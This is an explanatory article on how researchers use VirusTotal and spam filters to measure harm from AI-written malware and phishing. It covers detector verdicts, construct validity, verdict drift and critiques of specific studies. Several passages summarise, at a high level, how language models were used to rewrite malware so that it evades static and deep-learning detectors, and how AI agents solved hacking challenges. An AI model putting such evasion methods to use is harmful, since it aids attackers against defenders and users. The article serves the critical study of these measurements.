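# Using live malware scanners and spam filters to measure harm from AI

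## How malware scanners and spam filters became tests of AI output

Malware scanners check whether files are malicious, and spam filters do much the same for emails. Both exist to protect computer users, but since about 2023 AI researchers have also used them to measure harm from AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write working code and fluent email, so they might help criminals write malware (software that steals, spies or does damage) or phishing messages (emails that trick a reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). To measure this risk, a researcher has a model produce samples, submits them to a scanner or mail filter already in service, and counts how many go undetected, taking a higher count as a sign of a more dangerous model.

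In this research, a detector is any deployed product or service that classifies files, links or messages as malicious or not. A verdict is what one detector reports about one item at one time. Evasion means that a malicious item received a "not malicious" verdict from a stated detector at a stated time. The definition includes the detector and the time because another detector may well have flagged the same item, and the same detector may well flag it a week later.

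### One file's path through VirusTotal

VirusTotal is the largest online service for scanning suspicious files, according to *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The Spanish security company Hispasec launched it in June 2004 with a handful of virus scanners, and Google bought it in 2012. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (Abrams, 2017) quotes the service's own account of its purpose, which is to check suspicious samples with several antivirus products and to send antivirus labs the malware that their products miss.

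VirusTotal is a multi-engine scanner. It checks a file with many engines, each of which is one vendor's detector as it runs inside the service, and shows their verdicts side by side. VirusTotal's *How it works* lists the total as over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, which are lists of web addresses that a vendor considers harmful. The number varies, and files that the company discussed in *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) had totals of 76 or 77.

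The EICAR test file is a safe file to follow through the system. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research developed it with a partner organization so that people could check their antivirus software without handling a real virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that it is a legitimate 68-byte program that prints one line of text when run. Antivirus vendors have agreed to flag it anyway.

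A user can submit the file through VirusTotal's web page, a desktop uploader or a browser extension, but a script is more practical for hundreds of samples. According to *File Analyses*, part of the documentation for Google Threat Intelligence, a Google service that draws on VirusTotal, the analysis moves from "queued" to "in-progress" to "completed", and the results may be partial until it is completed. A script that collects them too early can therefore miss detections that the engines report later.

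The list has one entry per engine, which records the engine's version, the date of its latest signature update (a signature is a pattern that identifies known malware), the name the engine gives to whatever it found, and a category. The categories "malicious" and "suspicious" are self-explanatory. "Timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported" mean that the engine produced no verdict. "Harmless" means that the engine judged the file not to be malicious, whereas "undetected" means only that it made no judgement either way. When a paper reports evasion on VirusTotal, its count may therefore include engines that never judged the file harmless.

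The EICAR file is harmless, but none of the engines in a sample VirusTotal scan labeled it "harmless". The scan appears in a manual for VirusTotal's programming tools (copy hosted at man.uex.se), and it shows that 62 engines labeled the file "malicious", two returned "undetected" and nine could not handle the file type. VirusTotal condenses such a list into a fraction at the top of the page. In the sample in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of the 60 engines that reviewed a file flagged it. If the detection rate is the share of engines that flag a file, it depends on which engines are counted. For EICAR, the rate is 85 percent when all 73 entries count and 97 percent when the nine that could not read the file are excluded.

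VirusTotal also runs submitted programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, so that a human analyst can review its actions. It passes scan results to the participating vendors, who use them to improve their products. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* states that the service produces no scanning verdicts of its own. Whoever reads a report has to decide how to label the program, and *Maat* (2020), a study of how researchers interpret these reports for Android apps, found no standard procedure for turning the scan results into a label of "malicious" or "benign".

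### What different detectors look at

Static analysis examines a file's contents without running it. In the simplest case, an antivirus product recognizes the 68 characters of the EICAR file and raises an alarm. Static analysis can also work without an exact match. Microsoft describes rules in its antivirus software that look for characteristics a new file shares with known malware, so the software can catch modified versions of old threats. The US government standard reproduced in CSF Tools' *SI-3* covers both signatures and other methods, on the grounds that some malicious code has no effective signature yet.

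Behavioral detection identifies malware by what a program does while it runs. Microsoft says its behavior monitoring checks for signs such as a newly installed program making unusual changes to a user's existing files or adding itself to the list of programs that start with the computer. This method can detect a malicious program even if its file matches nothing on record.

An endpoint product is security software installed on a user's or a company's computer, and it usually combines several kinds of detection. In Microsoft Defender Antivirus, small models on the computer classify a file within milliseconds. If the file is unfamiliar, the software sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers, which analyze it with larger models and may run it in a sandbox. Microsoft's *Behavioral blocking and containment* describes an attack on 100 organizations in which opening an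 emailed document led to the installation of password-stealing malware. One layer recognized the attack's behavior and blocked it. Where the attack got past that layer, a second one stopped the malware as it started up and removed its files. Although this is a vendor's account of its own success, it illustrates how a later layer can stop an attack that an earlier one missed.

Spam filters weigh more than an email's text. The open-source filter SpamAssassin makes its scoring public. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter tests each email against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a cut-off. The default cut-off is 5.0, which the documentation calls "quite aggressive"; it suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. An email that triggers three rules worth 2.5, 1.8 and 1.2 points scores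 5.5, so it is marked as spam at the default cut-off but not at either of the higher ones. Gmail's workings are less open, but Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* says that Gmail may block an email because it contains words that look like spam or because its sender has a history of sending spam. Of these two, only the wording comes from the person or AI that wrote the email.

### False positives, recall and ground truth

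Every detector makes two kinds of error, and most disputes over AI-written samples stem from how a study counts these errors. The table below uses invented figures for a detector that examines 1,000 files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All files | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags. In this example, the detector flags 80 of 100, so its recall is 80 percent, and the 20 it misses are evasions. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags. The detector here produces nine, which is 1 percent of the harmless files.

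The detector's output supplies only the bottom row: 89 files flagged, 911 not. To split those totals into the rows above, researchers must know from a source other than the detector which files are malicious, and this knowledge is called the ground truth. A study that submits only AI-written malware fills in only the top row, and its recall figure depends on all 100 files being malicious. If 15 of the 20 unflagged files turned out to be broken, harmless programs, recall would rise from 80 percent to 94 percent (80 out of 85) without any change in the detector.

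Professional testers work hard to establish ground truth. For its false-alarm tests, the testing organization AV-Comparatives (2025) keeps a set of clean files, on which any alarm is an error, and it currently allows ten such errors before lowering a product's score. Some files can't be clearly classified as clean or malicious. Abrams describes an old prank program called rabbit.exe, which promised a picture of a bunny but instead played an embarrassing sentence loudly enough for the whole office to hear. On VirusTotal, 20 engines did not flag it, while the labels from the rest ranged from "joke" to "trojan", a term for malware that poses as something innocent. Abrams argues that neither flagging the file nor passing it is wrong, and that a competent tester would drop it from the test. The EICAR file is harmless, so every engine that flags it has, strictly speaking, produced a false positive,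 which the security company Webroot describes as "by design".

A stricter detector catches more malicious items but also flags more harmless ones, so vendors have good reason not to make their detectors as strict as possible. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* advises choosing a setting at which false positives are much rarer than misses, because for most people losing a real email is far more serious than receiving spam. Abrams similarly notes that a false alarm can cost a business much more than a missed detection. Some of the misses in any test therefore result from the vendor's choice to limit false alarms, and a researcher who attributes them all to the AI model will overstate its ability to evade detection.

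### Why AI researchers took them up

Before the current interest in AI, security researchers already relied heavily on VirusTotal to label malware and evaluate their own systems, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues observed in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. According to *Maat*, they did so because people cannot analyze and label new apps by hand as fast as new malware appears. This scoring method was therefore already available when language models began to produce code.

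The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes early examples. One 2023 study used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate 4,820 working malware variants and reported that detection rates varied widely among them. Another tested 160 variants from the later GPT-3.5-Turbo against six antivirus products. More recent studies used more engines. *MalGEN* (2025) submitted samples from several language models to VirusTotal and found that, on average, between 3.8 and 7.1 percent of engines flagged a file, depending on the model. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious add-on tools for AI agents, included VirusTotal as a representative commercial service, alongside scanners designed for such tools.

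Malware scanners and spam filters appeal to researchers partly because they are cheap to use. VirusTotal (2025) offers individual researchers and academics a free tier with file scanning and scripted access, subject to volume limits. The alternative, testing with real viruses, is expensive because EICAR advises doing it in a secure, controlled and independent laboratory. Mail filters are even easier to access, since anyone can open an email account.

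Using malware scanners also makes the grading more independent. A researcher who wants to show that a model is dangerous, or a company that wants to show that it is safe, has a stake in the result. The vendors behind VirusTotal's engines have no such stake and usually do not know that the study exists. This is an advantage over a test in which the same team writes and grades the samples, although the team still decides which samples to submit and how to summarize the verdicts.

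Defenders also use these services, which makes them more realistic tests than a detector a researcher builds for a single experiment. In VirusTotal's *We Made It, Together* (2024), a collection of anniversary tributes, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich says that one of the company's main security products draws on VirusTotal reports. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists VirusTotal as a resource but does not endorse it. Gmail's protections serve billions of people, according to Google product manager Kumaran (2022), and Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute.

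Researchers may be drawn to live detectors mainly because they don't have to grade the output themselves. Assessing malware directly means running it safely, establishing that it does what its author intended and estimating the damage it could cause. Assessing a phishing email means finding out whether people fall for it. Both tasks need expertise, and the second also needs human subjects and permission to deceive them. With a live detector, researchers only have to record the number a scanner returns or the folder a mail filter puts the message in, which is easier but measures the detector's response rather than the harm the sample could do.

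### Services with other users in mind

The main difficulty is that vendors built these services to protect users and change them for that purpose, without regard to anyone's measurements. The changes can come within minutes. In January 2020, Microsoft's software raised an alert about suspicious activity on a company's computer, caused by a new variant of a known hacking tool. Minutes later the software had identified the file as malicious and blocked it, and a few minutes after that it blocked further copies. A researcher who scanned the file before the alert and again later that day could have correctly recorded an evasion the first time and a detection the second.

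Vendors also remove mistaken detections. When an engine flags a harmless file, VirusTotal advises people to request a fresh scan first, because the vendor may already have fixed the mistake in an update. VirusTotal also notes that vendors very often configure their engines specially for its service, which is one reason it objects to using its results to compare products.

VirusTotal also chooses its participants for reasons other than research. In 2016 it restricted access for security companies that used its data without contributing analysis in return. The Star's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) reported the dispute as a setback for young firms. In June 2026, VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced an AI-based analyst for add-ons to a popular code editor, after a data breach that began with malicious add-ons of that type. Both decisions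 concerned the defense of computers, and neither included any provision for researchers who wanted to compare results from year to year.

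## What a "not detected" result is used to prove

When no engine flags a file, the result applies only to that file and those engines. Papers and headlines often treat it as a sign that an AI model endangers the public. The table lists five claims based on such results, from weakest to strongest, and the further evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These engines did not flag this file on this date. | A record of the file, the date, the engines and their verdicts |
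| A security product in use would miss the file. | A test of the complete product on a computer, with all its kinds of detection switched on |
| An attacker using the file would succeed. | Evidence that the file works, reaches a victim and achieves the attacker's aim before anyone stops it |
| AI made the difference. | A comparison with what the same attacker could do without AI |
| Society faces more harm. | Evidence that real attacks have become more frequent or more costly, after allowing for better defenses |

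A study can be entirely right about its scan results and still offer no evidence for the other four claims.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its users say it measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist who reports only the correlation and the conditions of the study has no interpretation to defend. But if the psychologist adds that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. Deciding between these interpretations takes other evidence, such as whether the scores also predict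 sweating when students are threatened with losing money.

Like a correlation, a scan result can have several explanations. An accurate record is enough to support the statement "Nine of 70 engines flagged this file on March 3." Concluding from it that the AI model produces dangerous malware also requires ruling out other explanations, such as that the file doesn't work or that the engines already missed the same malware before any AI altered it.

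AI researchers have begun to apply the idea to their own tests, with uneven results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides construct validity into narrower questions, two of which apply to malware scans. Content validity is whether a test covers everything it should or only the part that is easy to measure. A VirusTotal scan covers the easy part, because it leaves out much of what an antivirus product does once a program starts running. Predictive validity is whether a score predicts what happens in real use, which here means whether files that pass the scan also get past the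 defenses on a protected computer.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes how accurate data can mislead when people collect it for one purpose and then read it as evidence for a different claim. Engine verdicts are easy to misread this way because vendors produce them to protect their customers.

Comparisons between models can mislead even when every model's files are scanned with the same engines. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which deals with tests that try to make AI systems misbehave, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If one model's files went undetected more often because more of them were broken, the scan would rank that model as more dangerous even though it writes worse code.

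### From a scan to an attack

It is easy to mistake a scanning engine's result for that of a whole security product. Deep Instinct (2025), a security vendor, described a live demonstration in which an employee uploaded one newly created malicious program to VirusTotal. Eight of 73 engines flagged it, and the company concluded that 89 percent of security tools would have let it in. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion treats each engine as its vendor's whole product and ignores later layers that could stop the program once it runs. Deep Instinct sells a competing product, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the stronger conclusion.

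*Fixing What You Broke*, a paper from the security training organization SANS, examines whether VirusTotal and two other analysis services remain effective at detecting AI-generated malware. This is a reasonable question about the services, but a low score would not show how well a company's own computers are protected.

A product's failure to flag a file also doesn't mean that the attack succeeds. Someone has to receive the file and open it, and the program has to work long enough to be useful to the attacker. In a 2026 analysis, the security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement and found that signature-based antivirus software had flagged none of the code in 39 percent of them. The company took this as a sign that much of the malware had a new structure. But some samples failed before any malicious code could run, and when Arctic Wolf ran a selection in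 its laboratory, its own endpoint product blocked most of them before they started. This too is a vendor's report on its own product, but it shows that malware can match no signature and still fail as an attack.

### Showing that AI made the difference

Arctic Wolf also concluded that AI lets less skilled people build malware. It linked only 1.4 percent of the files to known attackers or campaigns and attributed the great majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors". But an unidentified author may be highly skilled. The collection also contained only files with signs of AI, so it could not show what the same authors would have produced without AI.

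A randomized trial can measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that researchers at the research organization RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges and allowed half of them to use AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

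That trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its results were soon out of date. In Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which can carry out long tasks largely by themselves. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost below $20, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The evidence that AI helps novices attack computers is therefore much stronger than it was a year ago, but it comes from tasks on systems that nobody was defending. The team called for future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

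*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), used a similar design. It recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI assistant. Access to AI was the only systematic difference between the groups, so a difference in their results would be hard to attribute to anything else. A VirusTotal scan of AI-written files has no such control group unless the researcher adds one, for instance by scanning comparable files that people wrote without AI.

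The claim that society faces more harm needs evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had tied to malicious cyber activity, which is at least evidence of what attackers do with AI. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples, of which only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint product. That concerns what reaches potential victims, and it may be evidence against the claim. Neither number measures damage, and an estimate of total harm would also have to account for AI's help to defenders, which, as Sperisen and colleagues note, attack-only tests leave out.

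### The ISSTA 2025 study

*From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware* is a five-page paper by He, Yan and colleagues for ISSTA 2025, a software-testing conference. They report that malware altered with the help of a language model had an average evasion rate of 89.92 percent across 12 commercial engines on VirusTotal. They conclude that people with "minimal technical expertise" can generate malware that evades static analysis.

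The team started with 2,036 real malicious programs that a research detector called MalConv recognized as malicious. After the team altered them, 98.62 percent got past MalConv. The researchers then submitted a random sample of 500 of these evasive files to VirusTotal. They counted the verdicts of 12 products whose vendors say they use machine learning for static analysis, and excluded products that rely on behavioral detection. One product missed all 500 files. The best one missed 80.36 percent, excluding 11 scans that timed out.

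This is a sensible way to test whether files that evade one static detector also evade others, and they usually did. It doesn't reliably show how often AI-altered malware evades detection in general, because every file had already evaded one detector and every engine used the same broad approach.

The average also gives little indication of how many files escaped all 12 engines. That share could be as high as about 80 percent if the engines mostly caught the same files, or zero if they caught different ones, since there were enough detections to cover all 500 files. He and colleagues don't explain whether their "benign" category includes VirusTotal's "undetected", which means only that an engine gave no opinion.

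A more serious gap is that the paper reports no VirusTotal scan of the original, unaltered files. MalConv detected all of them, but the commercial engines may not have. If an engine missed an original file, the altered version would count as an evasion even if the alterations had no effect.

The study had no human participants, so it did not test anyone with little expertise. The researchers built the software themselves, and the language model chose the next step from a fixed list they had programmed, so the experiment measured the output of a system designed by specialists. To support the conclusion about novices, the team would have had to recruit some and compare their results with and without the AI, as Aguirre and colleagues did for other hacking tasks.

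The evidence that AI made the difference is also mixed. He and colleagues compared their method with ten existing techniques against MalConv, but made no similar comparison in the VirusTotal test. One technique that used no language model did slightly better against MalConv, at 99.22 percent, although it left some of the files unable to run. The new method's main advantages were that it kept all the files working and needed far fewer attempts. The study supports only the weakest claim in the table well, and only for 500 selected files and 12 selected engines.

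### How 88 percent changed its meaning

Another widely repeated number dates from December 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now. As articles repeated it, they made stronger claims about what it meant, without any new experiment to support them.

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* describes using a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript. The rewriting changed the verdict of the company's own deep-learning detector from malicious to benign 88 percent of the time. The test covered "a few hundred" scripts, and the rewriting process used that detector's scores as its guide, so 88 percent is the success rate against the detector the process was trying to fool.

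Unit 42 gives VirusTotal figures for only one script, from a phishing page. Thirteen vendors flagged the original and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. This example includes a scan from before the rewrite, which He and colleagues' study lacks. Unit 42 also mentions large drops in the number of vendors that detected its samples, but does not publish the counts.

The article's third number, 10,000, is how many new samples the group made in a defense experiment by rewriting phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier. The group retrained its detector on these samples, and the detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10 percent.

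The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) correctly attributes the 88 percent to the company's "own malware classifier" in its text and mentions VirusTotal separately, in the next paragraph. The headline was less precise. Cyware's *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case* (2024), a short listing that credits The Hacker News, preserves a version of it that links the 10,000 training samples to the 88 percent and omits whose detector it was.

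Raywood's *LLM Could Generate Thousands of Malware Variants* also cites The Hacker News. It says the variants would get around detection in VirusTotal and "evade deep learning models in 88 percent of tests". The article changes the company's one model to "models" and combines VirusTotal and the percentage in one sentence.

Fabbri's *AI-Generated Malware Variants Evade Detection In 88% Of Cases* states that VirusTotal "only flagged 12% of the modified samples as malicious". Unit 42 published no such result. The 12 percent appears to come from subtracting 88 from 100. The article therefore presents a result from one company's classifier as a result from dozens of outside engines.

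By August 2025, a Fanatical Futurist headline claimed that the variants evaded "most cyber defense systems", although the article still attributed the 88 percent figure to the company's own classifier. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought the result applied to products in use, for which Unit 42 had reported no test.

### Why detector results still matter

Criminals pay to find out whether detectors will flag their malware, which is good evidence that detectors hinder them. In May 2025, authorities seized four web domains that offered such checks and tools for hiding malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Court documents allege that the services had links to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. The Record reported that Dutch police called the use of these services an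 "essential step in deploying malware". If an AI model could reliably produce files that detectors miss, it would save attackers work and money that they now spend on evasion. Evasion is therefore relevant to whether an attack succeeds, though it isn't enough to show that one will.

The ISSTA study also shows the benefit of independent testing. The evasion rate averaged almost nine percentage points lower across the outside engines than against MalConv, the study's chosen target, and was 18 points lower against one outside engine. Without VirusTotal, the paper would have had only the higher rate to report. The outside check helped Unit 42's case, because it showed that at least one rewritten script could get past detectors the company had not built.

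People can also come to trust an imperfect measure over time. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury had no obvious connection with that feeling. They came to accept the thermometer because its readings broadly agreed with touch, different observers got the same result, and it showed regularities that touch had missed. Researchers could build similar trust in scanner results by showing that files that pass the scan also work better against fully protected computers, and that attackers who use such files succeed more often.

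## Why the same file can get a different verdict next week

A researcher who submits a file to VirusTotal on Monday and again the following Monday may get different verdicts, even though the file has not changed. This change over time in a detector's verdicts on the same item is called drift. It matters for studies of AI-written malware because a single scan cannot show whether a detector will keep missing a file or would catch it the next morning.

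Drift is a change in one detector's verdict over time, which is different from disagreement between detectors at one moment. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners, including VirusTotal, on a public registry of instruction files for an AI agent. The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 entries that all three covered. Repeating the scans would show whether each scanner's verdicts were stable, but not which scanner was right.

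### A year of daily scans

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers to see how researchers dealt with drift in verdicts. Most ignored it, with 104 papers relying on a single set of scan results. A few others waited before collecting verdicts, but the waits ranged from ten days to more than two years, so researchers clearly didn't agree on how long was enough.

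The team then selected 14,423 Windows programs that users had first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018, so that it could follow the verdicts from the beginning. About half of the files were flagged by at least one engine on the first day, and the rest were flagged by none. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until September 30, 2019. Because of power cuts and other technical failures, the data cover 378 of the 396 days. The team excluded nine engines that VirusTotal added during the study and four that it removed, which left 65 engines and about 342 million verdicts.

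Nobody knew for certain which of these files were malicious, so the team added smaller sets of files already known to be malicious or harmless. These included 120 ransomware samples, which the team ran to confirm that they were malicious, and 236 harmless programs. The team scanned these files daily for between 70 and 105 days in the summer of 2019. All 120 ransomware samples derived from four programs, so they can't represent malware in general, but they were useful for checking whether the patterns in the main set also appeared in files whose nature was certain.

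### How often the verdicts changed

In the main set, engines changed their verdicts 2,571,809 times. Less than 1 percent of successive verdict pairs differed, so an engine's verdict on a given file usually stayed the same from one day to the next. But a VirusTotal report combines dozens of engines, which together produced roughly one change per file every two days. The changes were spread unevenly across files and engines. About 47 percent of the files had fewer than ten changes in the whole period, while one file had 1,054, and a single engine accounted for 14 percent of all changes.

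Most of the changes did not last. An engine would switch its verdict on a file and switch back the next day, which Zhu and colleagues call a "hazard", after the electronics term for a brief false signal. Hazards made up 68 percent of all changes, counting both the switch and the return. One engine's verdict on a single file changed ten times in the first two weeks of November 2018. A researcher who scanned that file only once in those two weeks would have recorded a detection if the scan fell on any of five days, and a miss on any of the other nine.

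The team also measured how long verdicts took to settle. Only 1,352 files (9.37 percent) kept the same verdicts from all 65 engines from day 50 to the end of the study. That is exactly the number of files that no engine ever flagged, so every file that any engine ever flagged had at least one verdict change after day 50.

A file counts as having fixed verdicts from the first day only if no engine changes its verdict in the next 11 months. Nine percent of files meet this standard. The share rises to 43 percent without the 15 most changeable engines, and to 88 percent when just the five steadiest are kept. Many changes also cancel out when a study counts a file as malicious only if several engines flag it. The result shows that individual verdicts keep changing, but not that the number of engines flagging a file changes much.

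A result of "no engine flagged this file" is less stable. Only 19 percent of the files that no engine flagged on the first day stayed unflagged throughout the study. Most of the later flags were glitches, however, and without them the share is roughly three-quarters. Some of the other flags were probably false positives, since many of the files may have been harmless. A single detection on a later day is therefore weak evidence too. The team advises scanning each file on three consecutive days, which is enough to identify most glitches. They saw little benefit in following files for months.

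The smaller sets showed similar patterns. Just over half of their verdict changes were glitches, and the engines as a group recognized more of the ransomware on the last day than on the first. The team also followed 2,071 new Android apps for 46 days. About 61 percent of the verdict changes were glitches, but the apps were steadier overall, with about 60 percent having no changes. The amount of drift evidently depends on the type of file, so figures for Windows programs may not hold for AI-written scripts.

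### What later studies found

*Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*, by Wang and colleagues, is the largest follow-up and was published at ACM's Internet Measurement Conference in 2023. It covers all of VirusTotal's scan data from a 14-month period, which comprises 847 million reports on more than 571 million files. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier datasets were too small and too uniform to support many of the conclusions drawn from them, and some of their own observations are inconsistent with previous research. The percentages from the 2018–2019 study are therefore best read as describing one set of Windows programs, not as constants.

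Wang and colleagues had about 40,000 times as many files as the other study, but an average of only 1.5 reports per file, and at least half of the files had just one. Their data can show how drift varies across file types, but it offers far fewer chances to observe a one-day glitch than daily scans do.

IMDEA Software (2023), a Spanish research institute, described an analysis of a related dataset of 328 million VirusTotal reports on 235 million files. About 600,000 files, or 0.3 percent, had no detections at first, but at least four engines flagged them later. A study that used only the first scan would have counted each of them as a complete evasion. The true number is probably higher, because at least 60 percent of the files had only one report, so any later change in their verdicts would have been missed.

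Once defenders know about a piece of malware, more antivirus engines tend to flag it over time. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues collected VirusTotal results for 635,478 samples from MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share malware. They followed 1,500 of the newest samples for 90 days, from November 2023 to February 2024. On the first day, about 64 percent of engines flagged the average sample. The share rose to almost 69 percent within 30 days and then stayed nearly level.

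A steady average is compatible with the finding that verdicts hardly settle, because individual engines can change in opposite directions. A researcher who reports the average share of engines that flag a file can expect a fairly steady figure after a month, but one who reports the verdicts of a few particular engines can't. The average also hides differences between kinds of malware. In the larger set, older results generally showed more detections, but for one family of related samples, age made no visible difference.

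Whether researchers should wait a month before scanning a file depends on the attack they are studying. An attacker may use a file within hours of making it, and the first day's verdicts are the relevant ones for that attack. A study of whether malware would keep working through a long campaign needs later verdicts. A first-day scan will usually produce the more alarming number, so a study that reports one should limit its conclusion to new files.

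Over longer periods, the movement toward detection is stronger. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared older verdicts on 44,383 malicious Android apps from 2013 with later ones. Detection had improved for 40,436, or 91 percent, and weakened for 439. By the dataset's own rules, 24 of the apps now count as benign, so drift can also remove a "malicious" label that researchers had treated as settled.

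The names that engines give to malware also change. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a re-scan of a well-known Android dataset in which about 19 percent of the family names differed from the original ones. The files did not become harmless, so this figure does not measure evasion. The changes would matter to a study that used the engines' names to report which kinds of malware an AI model could write.

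Some researchers now plan for drift when they build datasets. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection for testing malware classifiers, the team looked up files on the day someone first submitted them to VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They made sure that any file that seemed benign was rescanned at least 30 days after its first submission, and they labeled each file from its most recent verdicts. This is sensible for deciding whether a file is malicious, but a study of evasion that kept only the latest verdicts would lose the misses it set out to count.

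### Updates, uneven rollout and unexplained changes

Zhu and colleagues used the engine versions and update dates in VirusTotal's reports to look for the causes of the changes in their main set.

| What differed between the two scans | Share of verdict changes |
|---|---|
| The engine had a newer update date on the second scan | 67 percent |
| The second scan used an older update, or a different version with the same date | 3 percent |
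| Neither the update date nor the version | 15 percent |
| Unknown, because the report lacked this information | 15 percent |

Engine updates are the most common reason a file's verdict changes. Most of these updates changed only the engine's date and left its version number the same, so a study that records versions without dates will miss them.

The 67 percent figure may overstate how many verdict changes were caused by updates. According to the same study, VirusTotal updates its engines daily, so a verdict change with some other cause would often come with a newer date too. The researchers could rule out an update only when the date had stayed the same, so the true share of changes with no known cause may be higher than 15 percent.

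Uneven rollout happens because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine on different machines, and the copies do not all receive an update at the same moment. A file may go to an updated copy on Tuesday and an older one on Wednesday. This accounted for only 3 percent of changes, but it can affect many files at once. On day 175 of the study, one engine had glitches on 3,739 files, about a quarter of the set. For most of them, the engine's update date was much newer that day than the day before or after. A researcher who scanned that day could not have noticed the problem from a single report.

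In 15 percent of the changes, an engine gave two different verdicts on the same file even though its version and update date were the same. Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for this, and they found that querying VirusTotal several times resolved very few changes. They could not use the vendors' desktop products to investigate, since those differ from the engines on VirusTotal. One possible cause is that some engines consult their vendor's servers, where information can change without a new version number. Whatever the cause, a researcher who records every version and date still can't be sure of getting the same verdict again.

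### Missing engines and old reports

A file's total can also change when no engine has changed its verdict, because VirusTotal changes the list of engines. The total can also stay the same when engines have changed their verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared reports from July and November 2019 on a small group of malicious apps. For two apps, VirusTotal had dropped engines that correctly flagged them, so those detections disappeared from the reports. A third app had the same total on both dates, but only because one engine had changed from benign to malicious and another had changed from malicious to benign.

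An engine can also change while staying on the list. *Maat* describes one that labeled Android apps more accurately in 2018, before VirusTotal changed the engine's version. In the same paper, almost 85 percent of apps had at least one verdict change between two collection dates, and more than half had at least two.

A result can also look stable because nobody has scanned the file again. Looking up a report on VirusTotal does not trigger a new scan. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) uses 25.1 million reports that researchers looked up between December 2015 and May 2016, and some of the scans dated from as early as May 2006. A researcher who looks up a file again after a week, without requesting a new scan, may get last week's verdicts and mistake the perfect match for evidence that the result is repeatable. This may also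 affect the Twente figures. Haq and colleagues describe retrieving reports every day but not requesting new scans, so the level stretch after day 30 could partly reflect repeated old verdicts.

Results for phishing links have a further delay. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* that scan results did not appear on VirusTotal immediately after the scans, so an early check can miss detections.

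### How an upload can change the next result

A researcher can also cause drift by running the test, because VirusTotal shares uploads with the vendors whose engines are being tested. Dambra (2023) describes one channel, a real-time stream of reports on the files people submit, which carried more than 44 million reports in less than three months. If a vendor studies an uploaded AI-written sample and adds a way to recognize it, the second scan no longer measures how the engine handles an unfamiliar file.

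It is hard to say how large this effect is, because every file in the studies above was already on VirusTotal and none of the studies included a comparison group of similar files that vendors had never received. The rise of almost five percentage points that Haq and colleagues observed combines the effect of uploads with that of ordinary updates. Their samples were also on MalwareBazaar, which exists to bring malware to defenders' attention. A sample that is only on VirusTotal, which receives a million or more submissions a day, may attract less attention. An upload also doesn't guarantee detection. The rewritten phishing script that Unit 42 tested still had no detections four days later.

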